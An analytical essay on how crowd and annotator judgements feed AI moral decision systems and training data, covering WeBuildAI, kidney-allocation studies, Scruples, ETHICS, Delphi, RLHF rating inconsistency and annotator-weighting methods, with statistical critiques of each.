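People who run or use a service often know things about it that neither website visitors nor ethicists do. The voters in the food donation project were such people, and the designers of the Moral Machine's voting system described them as obviously well informed. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the project in full. 412 Food Rescue had to decide which organisation should receive each donation of surplus food. Choosing the nearest one saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food may not reach the people who need it most. The 23 participants were the three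 staff members who oversee the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

In the first session, participants thought aloud while answering 40 to 50 questions, each comparing two possible recipients that differed in up to eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. In the second session, they wrote their own scoring rule, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the model learned from their choices. In the third session, they looked at unlabelled graphs of the learned model and their own rule, went through the cases where the two disagreed, and chose whichever better represented their beliefs. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their rule.

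Lee and colleagues tested both models on 50 new comparisons from each of 14 participants. The learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average, while the participants' own rules predicted 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, and half of them reached at least 90%.

These figures measure agreement with people's choices, but people may not trust their own choices. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%. He thought that a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. If he was right to distrust them, the model that matched more of them was the worse guide to his considered judgement. Another participant noticed while writing a rule that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not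 matter.

The method also influenced what people thought about. Comparisons made one staff member think of everyday problems such as travel time, while writing a rule made her give priority to poor areas. She eventually chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. If comparisons draw most people's attention to practical matters, a dataset of comparisons will overstate how much people care about those matters, even if everyone is well informed.

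The table compares the project with the Moral Machine's voting system. The last row gives the standard error of the result on an evenly divided question, assuming that the voters are a random sample and their votes count equally.

| | Moral Machine voting system | Food donation system |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1,303,778 | 23 |
| Comparisons per voter | About 14 | 40 to 50, plus 50 to 100 more for 13 voters |
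| Features | 23 | 8 |
| Standard error | 0.04 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

The food donation system has a much better record of each voter's views, but it has too few voters to rely on random errors cancelling out. If each of 23 independent voters chose the better option 60% of the time, the majority would be right only about 84% of the time. The votes are also unequal. On average, participants wanted to give the staff 46% of the voting power, because the staff knew the whole operation, and the donors 11%. Each of the three staff members therefore has about eight times as much influence as a donor, and a mistake in one staff member's model can easily change a close decision.

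A group chosen for its knowledge can easily leave out the people a decision affects most. Here, the people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white.

Well-informed people can also share false beliefs. The staff commonly assumed that volunteers would care most about travel time, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave equal weight to recipients' needs. One staff member suspected that she had mostly heard from volunteers who complained. A volunteer who had put a lot of work into her model wondered whether the other participants had been as thoughtful.

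Lee and colleagues also ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20% of them, up from 5% under the human dispatchers, and the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The system also sent more food to poor areas. These are real improvements, but they don't prove that the participants' values were right. Random selection spread donations even more evenly, and the dispatchers' record was uneven partly because they tended to remember organisations they had recently helped.

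Even well-informed voters can only choose from the options they are given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may even hold back progress towards justice. For instance, a parent who ranks the available schools cannot say that all of them need more money.

### Reasons that choices do not reveal

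Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans in 2024 about who should get a kidney, to find out how people reach their decisions. They recruited members of the public through Prolific, explained dialysis to them and asked which facts about patients should matter. Each person then chose between two patients in three comparisons, two of which were the same for everyone, and explained their choices.

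People often valued the same fact for different reasons. Some prioritised the patients who had waited longest because those patients probably needed a kidney most urgently, some because they had suffered longest on dialysis, and others because it was fair to take people in turn. The interviewers had mentioned that patients survive on dialysis for an average of five to ten years, which led several participants to count waiting time only if it fell within that range.

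Reasons also determine whether new information would change an answer. Some participants took heavy drinking or smoking as a sign that a patient would not look after the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings were partly to blame for their illness. Suppose a study showed that former heavy drinkers take good care of their transplants. That would give participants who were worried about the kidney's care a reason to change their minds, but not those who blamed the patients. Before the study, both groups would have chosen the light drinker and a model trained on their choices would have given them the same feature weights, so the choices alone can't show which answers depend on a false belief.

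This makes it difficult to leave the facts to experts and the values to the public. One participant doubted that dependants should count, since a patient who has them won't necessarily take care of the kidney. Doctors could check how patients with and without children fare after a transplant, but the result would hardly matter to participants who wanted to protect the children.

Talking through their reasons in a single conversation led four of the 20 participants to change their opinion on whether a fact was relevant, even though they learned nothing new about the patients. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but then used it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were uncertain about their decisions, and some of them wanted more information. The sample is small, and people's explanations do not always match how they choose.

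### A proposal to correct the crowd's answers

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose removing shared errors by predicting what people would say without them. In their example, a surgeon is woken at 3 a.m. and has minutes to decide which patient should get a kidney. He is groggy, has no time to read the patients' charts and presumably likes some patients more than others. A program trained on hundreds of his calmer decisions could predict what he would probably choose if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased. If the prediction differed from his decision, he would have a reason to reconsider.

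To apply this to the public, researchers would first ask people which facts should and should not influence the decision, tidy up the list, and have new respondents check it. They would then train a model on comparisons in which those facts conflict, and correct it for three kinds of error:

- Ignorance: give different respondents different amounts of information, and measure how their answers change.
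- Confusion: describe patients by three, six or nine facts, and see whether people rely on a fact only when there are many to consider.
- Bias: hide facts such as race, then check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of a kidney, in case other facts such as postcodes reveal race indirectly.

This plan allows for errors that respondents share, whereas the designers of the voting system relied on errors cancelling out. It also makes a huge crowd less useful. Suppose 45% of a million respondents favour a patient with skin cancer in remission, but 55% of a random group of 500 who have read about the prognosis do. A designer could correct the crowd's figure by adding ten points, but the group of 500 already gives the informed answer, with a standard error of about two points. The million uninformed answers are useful mainly for dilemmas that the experiment did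 not cover, and only if information has a similar effect there.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have not tested all of these steps, and they accept that some will be difficult. For example, a fact may matter more in a long description because the respondent is confused, or because its importance depends on another fact. Two interview participants counted dependants only when the children or the patient were young. This exception is sensible, but a correction for confusion might remove it.

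### Who decides what counts as ignorance or bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg credit Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, with the idea of asking what people would say if they knew more. Marshall wrote in 1972 that Americans knew too little about the death penalty and would reject it if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that a 1976 study confirmed this. But Marshall himself opposed the death penalty, and the facts he considered critical were probably ones that supported his view. A supporter might have chosen other true facts and persuaded people to favour it.

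The same problem arises when allocating kidneys. Some interview participants thought obesity should count because it can make surgery less successful, while others were reluctant to use it because it can result from genes or poverty. Respondents who read only about surgery would probably give obese patients lower priority than respondents who read only about genes. Giving everybody both facts is better, but nobody can include every relevant fact, and people who read too many may become confused.

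For Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, a corrected judgement is better if the new information is relevant and the respondents themselves see it as relevant. Letting respondents decide avoids imposing the researcher's values, and it suits a designer who wants to capture people's own considered judgement. But the researcher can still influence the result by choosing which facts people see.

They also let respondents decide which influences are biases. In their surveys, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion, wealth and reliance on government assistance should not affect who gets a kidney. Respondents were divided on criminal records, mental health and dependants. This test can expose prejudices that people act on but reject when asked directly. If people say that wealth is irrelevant but keep choosing richer patients, a designer can correct their choices by their own standard. The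 slider answers suggest that the preference for high-status characters in the Moral Machine data may be an error of this kind.

But a prejudice that most people openly endorse would pass the test, because the crowd judges its own biases. Almost all respondents thought that age should affect who gets a kidney, so a corrected model would still favour younger patients. If prioritising the young is unjust, as the German commission held in the case of cars, this method would not reveal it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not claim that it would, and they describe the corrected judgements as evidence about what is right, which can still be wrong.

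## Audits of datasets and trained models: what crowd labels teach

Language models learn moral judgements about much more than crashes and kidney transplants, including everyday behaviour such as lying to a friend or shutting the door on a salesman. Researchers pay people to label short descriptions of such behaviour, or collect verdicts that people have posted online. When the people who supply the labels (annotators) disagree, researchers have to decide whether to keep the disagreement, delete it or reduce it to one answer. Their choice affects which errors a model learns.

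### Keeping or removing disputed answers

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) preserves the disagreement among respondents. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply that the poster, someone else, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or that they need more information. The dataset records all 626,714 votes as counts, so a model can learn that a community was split 60 to 40.

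Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post, partly to make the votes more independent, but the forum is public, and a persuasive early comment can sway people who read it before voting. The votes are also spread very unevenly, with an average of 19 per anecdote but eight or fewer for half of them. On an evenly divided story, eight independent votes give a standard error of 18 percentage points, so it is often impossible to tell from the counts whether a split reflects real controversy or chance.

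Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) instead removed disputed examples from the ETHICS dataset, described in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They assembled more than 130,000 examples to test whether models can predict moral judgements that most people share. Mechanical Turk workers wrote clear-cut scenarios, and other workers relabelled them. For everyday morality, justice and duties, the researchers kept an example only if at least four of five relabellers agreed. For character traits, all three relabellers had to agree. Longer stories from the Reddit forum needed at least 100 votes, with 95% of them for the same verdict. The researchers also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

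A filter like this removes random error far better than shared error. If five people answer by flipping coins, four or more of them will agree only 37.5% of the time, so the filter discards most of these examples. If nine in ten people share a prejudice, four or more out of five will give the prejudiced answer 92% of the time, so the example usually stays in the dataset with a label that looks reliable.

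Hendrycks and colleagues made one check that could reveal errors shared across a culture. They had workers in India relabel the short everyday scenarios, and the workers' majority answer matched the dataset's label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar idioms explain many of the differences. But the examples had already passed the agreement filter, so we can infer little from the result about questions on which cultures are likely to differ.

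*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, which was trained on a combination of earlier datasets, including Scruples and ETHICS. Users could enter almost any everyday situation and get a short verdict such as "It's rude". A single verdict doesn't show whether nearly all annotators would agree with it or only a slim majority.

### How well models learned the labels

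In 2020, the best model that Lourie and colleagues tested on the Reddit anecdotes scored only 0.31 on F1, while people scored 0.49. F1 measures how well a model finds the cases in each category without raising false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers estimated that even someone who knew exactly how likely people were to vote each way would score 0.71, because the community disagrees and some recorded verdicts can't be predicted.

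The results were much better on short comparisons. The researchers paired 10,000 actions from the anecdotes and asked at least five Mechanical Turk workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The best model scored 0.78, against 0.80 for people and an estimated maximum of 0.85. Much of the difficulty with the anecdotes was therefore probably in following a long story.

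Lourie and colleagues also compared training on all the votes with training on only the majority verdict. Most methods that used all the votes predicted the distribution of opinion only slightly better. On the anecdotes, the better model's prediction error fell from 1.043 to 1.027, when the lowest possible error was about 0.74. One method did no better than training on the majority verdict, apparently because anecdotes with thousands of votes dominated its training.

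On ETHICS, the most accurate model matched 90.4% of the labels for everyday morality in the ordinary test and 63.4% in a test of harder examples. These models are long out of date, but one of their weaknesses came partly from the data. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters were almost evenly split, and checked whether the models were less certain about these than about clear cases. Given one story of each kind, a model was less certain about the controversial one only 56 to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models had learned from examples on which nearly everyone agreed, so they had little chance to learn to recognise a disputed question.

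Wording affected the models too. One that rated how pleasant a situation is gave 0.2 to "My cup is half full" and −1.7 to "My cup is half empty". Another gave a 55% probability that it was clearly wrong to advise a woman named Lauren to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool", but 46% if her name was Ruth. Nobody knows whether these differences came from the annotators or from the models' earlier training text, but an agreement filter did not prevent them.

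Delphi did better at recognising how context changes a judgement. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On new examples from its own collection, its judgement matched the label 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly, including their prejudices, would score 100% on this test.

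Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi had "pervasive biases and inconsistencies". Users of the public demonstration soon found examples. Futurism reported in October 2021 that Delphi labelled a white man walking towards you at night "okay" and a black man doing the same "concerning". Many annotators may have shared this prejudice, or the model may have learned it from internet text before training on their labels.

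### Averages and moral authority

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole approach in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the Delphi paper. They argued that averaging annotators' judgements shows what those annotators tend to think but gives the result no moral authority. Yet a system that answers "It's wrong" is passing moral judgement, whatever its designers intended. Averaging also favours the majority view among annotators and leaves out people with other values.

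Jiang and colleagues respond that Delphi is descriptive, meaning it predicts people's moral judgements and does not establish what is right. They defend learning from the crowd by citing Rawls's 1951 procedure for deriving moral principles from people's judgements about particular cases. Rawls later argued that this procedure has to be combined with reasoning from principles of justice, which sometimes overrule widely held beliefs. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step that supplies only the part learned from people's judgements.

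This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Delphi claims to know what is right, but the appeal to Rawls also exposes a weakness in the crowd labels. Rawls's 1951 procedure accepts only considered judgements by competent people who have looked carefully into the facts, have nothing to gain from the answer, and would give the same answer at other times. A Reddit vote or a paid annotator's click may meet none of these conditions. A descriptive model can also describe people's moral views inaccurately if annotators' hasty answers differ from their considered judgements.

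### Ratings of AI answers

Chatbot developers have collected ratings on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many of these ratings do not reflect real preferences and that the resulting errors don't simply average out.

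They examined two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the answers. The other comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests because they wanted to study disagreement.

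Some PRISM participants had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello", though few people have a moral view about a chatbot's greeting. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they saw no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences that people had made up on the spot. These cases show how large contradictions can be, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected them for their large differences.

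To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers used a program to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted a person's scores for two such prompts as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of scores in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms scores came from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the two requests differed in meaning, so some of the differences in scores were reasonable. For example, a request for students' personal details is more intrusive than a question about how a school records grades.

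The other three pairs are more informative because, in the researchers' view, both versions asked for the same thing.

| Subject of the two requests | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Average score, first version | Average score, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

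More than a fifth of the annotators changed their scores by over 30 points on the software request, but about as many went up as down, so the average hardly moved. A similar proportion did so on the reactor request, but there the changes did not cancel out, and the average fell by 15 points. However, a single researcher judged which requests were equivalent. One reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown, so some annotators may have had a good reason to score them differently.

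### Inconsistent annotators and lenient ratings

To compare annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each of them an inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator who had rated at least five requests on a theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings.

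A ratio well below 1 means someone rated requests on the same theme more similarly than requests in general. The researchers take this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

They then split the annotators at the median inconsistency. The less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average, and an annotator's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average rating. The paper's best-known finding is that removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

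Purely random errors would have left the two halves with nearly the same average. So if the less consistent half's lower ratings are errors, they are shared errors, which do not cancel out. This is the strongest direct evidence from AI training data against the claim that noise cancels out, but it needs several qualifications.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the sample, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering. Because the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, which is still a substantial change on a 100-point scale.

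The figure of 18.6% is harder to reconstruct. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe repeatedly drawing panels of five annotators from everyone, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the more consistent half gave a different majority verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and the less consistent half on 11 (7%). Together, these are 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two comparisons. If it does, removing the less consistent half changed about one verdict in nine, rather than nearly one in five.

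### What random removal would do

Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare these changes with the effect of removing annotators at random. The comparison matters because any smaller group will reverse some close decisions. If 60% of a large group consider a request harmful, two panels of five drawn at random from it will reach different majority verdicts 43% of the time.

Drawing many panels and combining the results avoids this problem, but each half of the sample still contains only 50 people. Suppose 52 of the 100 annotators rate a request as harmful. In a random half, the share will typically differ from 52% by about five points, so the verdict will change roughly a third of the time. If the shares for the 150 requests were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a random half would change about six verdicts. If they all lay between 25% and 75%, which may be more realistic for a dataset full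 of borderline requests, it would change about 12.

Chance could therefore account for many of the 17 changes in one half and all 11 in the other. The direction of the changes would be better evidence than their number, but the paper doesn't report it. Using a random half of the annotators should change about as many verdicts from harmless to harmful as from harmful to harmless, while removing lenient annotators should mostly change verdicts from harmless to harmful.

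For the average ratings, the researchers' statistical test implies that two random halves would typically differ by about 2.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 13.2. The evidence that inconsistent annotators lean towards leniency is much firmer than the evidence about changed verdicts, which lacks this comparison.

### Strictness or consistency

The inconsistency ratio measures how much a person's ratings vary across different PluriHarms requests on one theme, and some of those requests are more harmful than others. It does not measure whether people contradict themselves, because nobody rated the same request twice.

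Suppose two annotators rate the same five requests about self-harm, ordered from least to most dangerous. One gives ratings of 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both have an overall variance of 800, their inconsistency ratios are about 0.02 and 1. The first annotator, who is much stricter, looks extremely consistent. The second seems to have no real preferences, despite putting the requests in the right order and distinguishing between them more carefully. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated, because people who rate everything on a serious theme near 100 have little room to vary.

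Even if the ratio did identify people with unstable views, the lower ratings would not necessarily be mistaken. The stricter annotators may have reacted to alarming words without reading the whole request. Settling this would require comparing these ratings with ratings from people who had more time and information. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve the models trained on their ratings.

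They also found no easy way to screen out inconsistent annotators beforehand. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, and annotators did not divide into good and bad groups. Passing attention checks did not prevent inconsistency either.

Li and colleagues instead treat disagreement in the same ratings as evidence that people hold different values, and they found some patterns in it. For example, annotators who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men and more educated people gave lower ones. But such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Much of the rest could reflect unmeasured values, noise or both.

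### Deleting disagreement or learning from it

Researchers who train programs to recognise moral language have also tried both approaches. Many of them use a theory that sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022), Mokhberian and colleagues looked for bad labels in three datasets labelled with these foundations. They measured how much annotators disagreed about each text and whether each label fitted the labels of texts with similar content. Removing the labels that looked noisy made the classifiers more accurate.

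*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) kept the disagreement between annotators and modelled it. The dataset contained 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators, and most tweets received three or four labels. For each moral foundation, an annotator could say that a tweet expressed the virtue, the vice or neither. Agreement was low to moderate, and lowest for authority, loyalty and purity.

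The simpler model gives each of the three labels a score based on the text. It then adds three numbers specific to the annotator, one to each score, so the harm label scores higher for someone who often sees harm in tweets. A fuller model uses 771 numbers for each annotator, which lets it account for different people responding to different features of a text. The table shows how well the models predicted individual annotators' labels, with F1 out of 100.

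| Model | Numbers for each annotator | F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 62.6 |
| Personal leanings | 3 | 66.8 |
| Personal response to the text | 771 | 72.8 |

A good part of what looks like noise in these labels must follow a pattern, because pure noise cannot be predicted, but the pattern need not reflect a moral perspective. Two of the annotators tended to say that tweets expressed neither the virtue nor the vice of care or fairness. They may have had a demanding idea of what counts as a moral statement, or they may have found "neither" the quickest answer, and the model would learn either habit equally well. Ren and colleagues got similar results from the simpler model when they replaced its learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator had used each label. A favourite answer is less able to explain two other annotators, who had similar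 leanings on care but opposite ones on fairness.

The 2022 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different goals. Deleting disputed labels helps a program learn the consensus, while modelling annotators helps it predict individuals. When Ren and colleagues tested their models on one combined label per tweet, the simpler model did about as well as the standard one and the fuller model did much worse. Mokhberian has since worked on both approaches, and was first author of a 2024 study that models individual annotators' perspectives.

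Neither approach deals with an error that all annotators share. A noise audit identifies labels that differ from the others, so it misses a mistake that everyone makes. The simpler model of Ren and colleagues includes a penalty that pushes the annotators' average leaning towards zero, so if all 23 overestimated the harm in a certain kind of tweet, the model would attribute the higher ratings to the tweets rather than to the annotators.

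Combining labels can also lose information even when nobody has made a mistake. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to questions about life in Malaysia. Three people judged the same three answers to each question and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers each had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one of them. The researchers attribute this to the country's different cultural and historical perspectives. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957 or 1963, depending on whether one means Malaya or the larger federation.

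Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won majority support on about 80% of questions, so the 79% alone does not show that different perspectives were responsible. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, and a larger panel for each question would help separate real agreement from a general willingness to accept answers.

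### Weighting annotators by accuracy

Instead of deleting labels, a designer can give more weight to better annotators. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases such as several doctors examining the same patients when nobody knows the true diagnosis. It estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional truth.
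2. Compare each annotator's answers with it, and estimate how often he or she gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every question, so that more accurate annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

In the simplest case, a question has two equally likely answers and an annotator is right with probability a whichever is true. The annotator's vote then has weight log[a/(1 − a)]. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4, so the first can outvote five of the second. Someone who answers by flipping a coin has a weight of zero. The method therefore corrects for careless answers very well, and much better than counting everyone equally.

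But the method estimates how often each annotator misses the right answer, so it has to assume that every question has one. If two people disagree about whether loyalty to a friend justifies a lie, and both would keep their view after reflection, neither has made an error by the standard of considered judgement. The method will still choose one answer and lower its estimate of the other person's accuracy. It also assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed, the same assumption that causes problems in Condorcet's theorem.

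Suppose ten people answer 100 questions and agree on 80 of them. The other 20 concern homeless people, and seven of the ten share a prejudice that leads them to the wrong answer. The method will estimate that these seven are right almost every time and the other three only about 80% of the time. It will then give less weight to the three on every question, although they were the only ones who got all 100 right.

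Lourie and colleagues used a related program to vet the workers who compared pairs of actions in Scruples. The program scores people's reliability by how well they agree with others, so it can exclude someone who clicks at random, but it may also exclude someone with unusual moral views. Weighting people by how consistently they answer, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem because it compares each person's answers only with one another, but it would still give full weight to a prejudice that someone holds consistently.

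### Ratings and written principles at AI companies

The leading companies now combine human ratings with written principles. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic lists human feedback and training on a set of principles among its methods, and says it engages workers through outside platforms for tasks that include choosing between answers. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution describing how Claude should behave and why. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, work that human raters used to do.

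For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to questions on which values differ. It compared their rankings with the Model Spec, the document that sets out its principles, and revised some passages where the two didn't match. OpenAI used the public's answers as advice for the people who write the rules, much as the Moral Machine team wanted policymakers to use its data.

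Neither company says in these documents how much of a model's moral behaviour comes from ratings and how much from principles. Replacing human raters with a model also makes shared errors more likely, just as they are when many survey respondents consult the same chatbot.
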